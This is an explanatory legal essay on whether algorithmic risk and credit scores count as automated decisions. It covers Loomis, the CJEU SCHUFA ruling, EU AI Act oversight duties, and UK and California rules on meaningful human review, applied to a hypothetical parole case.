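Calling the output of the model advice or a vote does not determine its legal status. If a court treats the output as the decision, Carter's board may need specific legal authority to use it, and Carter may gain a right to have a person reconsider his case. The law has no single test for this. The leading American case depended on the reasons a judge gave, and the leading European one on how closely lenders followed a score. Newer rules in Britain and California depend on what the human reviewer does.

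### Loomis and the score as one factor

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, the risk tool used in Vaccaro and Waldo's experiments, and he was rated high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. The sentence was six years of confinement and five of supervision.

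Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process in three ways. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use such scores.

He first argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could dispute the answers or argue that the scores were wrong. With that report, a defendant can correct a wrong arrest count but can't find out whether the formula gives arrests too much weight.

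Loomis also argued that a score based on groups of similar offenders denied him an individualized sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score were the determinative factor, but thought that a score used as one factor among several gives the judge more information about the defendant. Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took account of sex. The court accepted that this made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether the practice would survive one.

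Under the ruling, judges may not use risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. Nor may a score be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence, and any pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must warn them that:

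- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

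The court's solution resembles the one in *Booker*, which kept the federal sentencing guidelines as advice. But its limits are hard to reconcile. The court barred judges from using risk scores to decide whether to imprison an offender, yet allowed them to use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that is hard to apply.

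Under *Loomis*, courts review a judge's stated reasons, which may not reveal how much the score influenced the sentence. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. Nobody can verify such a statement for a single case, and experiments on anchoring suggest that even the judge might not know whether it is true. A judge could give the score half the weight and still satisfy *Loomis* by listing enough other reasons.

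*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and it concerned sentencing. The court noted that defendants at sentencing have protections that may not apply to many decisions made by corrections staff. Applying the ruling's limits to a parole board is therefore an inference.

### SCHUFA and the score that lenders follow

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.

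SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on the probability that they will repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

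The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law, allowing a credit agency and a bank to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not know how the scoring worked.

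A score that is classified as a decision can still be lawful. Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also have safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

How strongly a lender must draw on a score remains unclear. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what lenders did. The Utah bail trial showed that how often officials agree with a tool is a poor measure of its influence, so a court would do better to compare decisions made with and without the score.

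It is unclear how *SCHUFA* would apply to Carter. His board owns its model and could explain the score itself, so the gap in legal protection that worried the CJEU would be smaller. European criminal justice authorities also mostly follow a separate directive, which has a similar rule on automated decisions, but the CJEU did not interpret that directive in *SCHUFA*.

### Article 14 and the duty to allow oversight

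The EU's AI Act regulates a system's design even when a person makes the decision. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the article names as a particular concern for systems that give recommendations.

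Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. There, with some exceptions, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it when it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duty will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. The earlier date covers AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review explains. Software that reads mammograms would probably fall under the later date, because medical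 devices count as products.

### What a human reviewer must do in Britain and California

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

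The Act is more permissive than the EU rule. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data.

The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but the British regulator has proposed criteria. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

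- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

This has to happen for every person before the organisation applies the decision. The ICO does not count designing the system or entering the data as meaningful involvement. But these criteria come from draft guidance. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

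The Act uses a much weaker test for intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An override button that nobody ever pressed could therefore keep a decision from counting as entirely automated, but it should not be enough under the general test.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define human involvement. A reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no reviewer meets all three requirements, the business is using automated decision-making technology.

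Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions like hiring have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using it, explain on request how it produced a result, and usually let them opt out. Government bodies are not businesses under these rules, so a Californian parole board would be exempt.

### Classifying the designs

The table separates what these judgments and rules establish from what they only suggest.

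| Design | Settled | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Visible score | A Wisconsin judge may consider it as one factor. In the EU, a credit score is itself a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. | A parole score is advice if commissioners weigh it against a full hearing. |
| Default with reasons for departures | In California, accepting an output without analysing it is not human involvement. | The output is advice only if officials also examine the cases in which they accept it. |
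| Tie-breaking vote | Neither *Loomis* nor *SCHUFA* dealt with a panel. | The output is probably the decision in split cases, especially if the vote is sealed. |
| Automatic clearing of easy cases | If no person considers a case, there is no human involvement in it. | Clearing a scan probably affects the patient enough to count as a significant decision. |

Letting a recommendation stand unless an official gives reasons for rejecting it can fail because nobody has to explain an acceptance. *Loomis* requires judges to explain what else supports a sentence even when they agree with the score, but the Home Office's IPIC tool requires an explanation only when officials reject its recommendation. Under the ICO's draft, organisations should record how a person was involved, and an unexplained acceptance may leave little to record. Requiring reasons for both acceptances and rejections would solve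 this.

The tie-breaking vote is the hardest design to classify. Two people, Lowe and Marsh, have heard Carter, and he can't be released unless at least one of them votes for it, so the decision is arguably not *solely* automated. But once they have split, the model's output alone determines whether he is released, and nobody can change the result.

Much depends on which cases a court counts. If the commissioners split in 8 percent of hearings, the model determines the outcome in only that 8 percent, but it does so in every split case. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, which favours looking only at Carter's case. A court could still decide that two long human deliberations are enough involvement. In Britain, ministers could settle the question themselves, because the Act lets them specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful.

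Sealing the model's vote improves the panel's accuracy but weakens its legal position. Commissioners who vote before the output is opened don't meet California's requirement that businesses analyse it, or the ICO draft's requirement that people be able to change the decision afterwards. If the vote is open, both commissioners have at least read the output and can outvote it together. A board could keep the vote sealed and, after a split, give the output to a third commissioner with full authority to decide. That would probably count as human involvement, but the output would then be a recommendation instead of a vote.

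Automatic clearing is easier to classify. Under the ICO's draft, spot checks don't make the unchecked decisions human ones. Those made in the MASAI trial's screening programme would probably count as human decisions because a radiologist still read every scan. A programme that cleared scans without any human reading would also use health data, so in Britain it would need either the woman's explicit consent or a legal basis that includes a substantial public interest.

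Britain's separate rules for law enforcement cover only decisions that adversely affect the person. If those rules apply to a parole board, as seems likely, automatic denials of parole would need safeguards but automatic releases would not.

### Whether the human is only a formality

Critics can argue that these rules encourage institutions to employ someone to click "accept". According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*, the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many of these employers had described their tools as decision support.

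A nominal reviewer can leave people worse off than no reviewer, because the rights to contest a decision and obtain human intervention under Article 22 and its British replacement apply only to solely automated decisions. An institution escapes the corresponding duties if it persuades a regulator that its reviewer is meaningfully involved, though LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, notes that other laws often still require review and transparency. The reviewer's signature can also shield the institution from blame, as a recommendation can shield a judge.

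Genuine review does not reliably make decisions more accurate. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A legal requirement that reviewers have the power to change decisions can therefore introduce errors.

Human review can serve purposes other than improving predictions. Justice Abrahamson, in a separate opinion in *Loomis*, wanted judges to discuss a risk tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would give appeals courts something to examine, and give the defendant and the public an explanation they could understand. A reviewer can also correct a conviction wrongly listed in Carter's file and answer for the decision in court. None of this requires the reviewer to predict arrests better than the model. Similarly, the people harmed by MiDAS and Robodebt needed someone to look at their payslips, which takes no skill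 at forecasting.

This is a good argument for review by someone with enough time to read the file and explain the result, but not for a mere signature, which provides neither reasons nor a real chance to correct a mistake. California's rules may make a nominal reviewer harder to hide, because a business's notice must explain how it uses the output to make the decision. That explanation may include, for example, the role of a person whose part in the decision does not qualify as human involvement.

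California also lets a business refuse opt-outs if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The business avoids paying for a review of every decision, but only people who appeal can benefit. Suppose a lender automatically rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If 30 of those 100 appeal and the reviewer overturns 24 of the rejections, 76 people are still wrongly denied loans.
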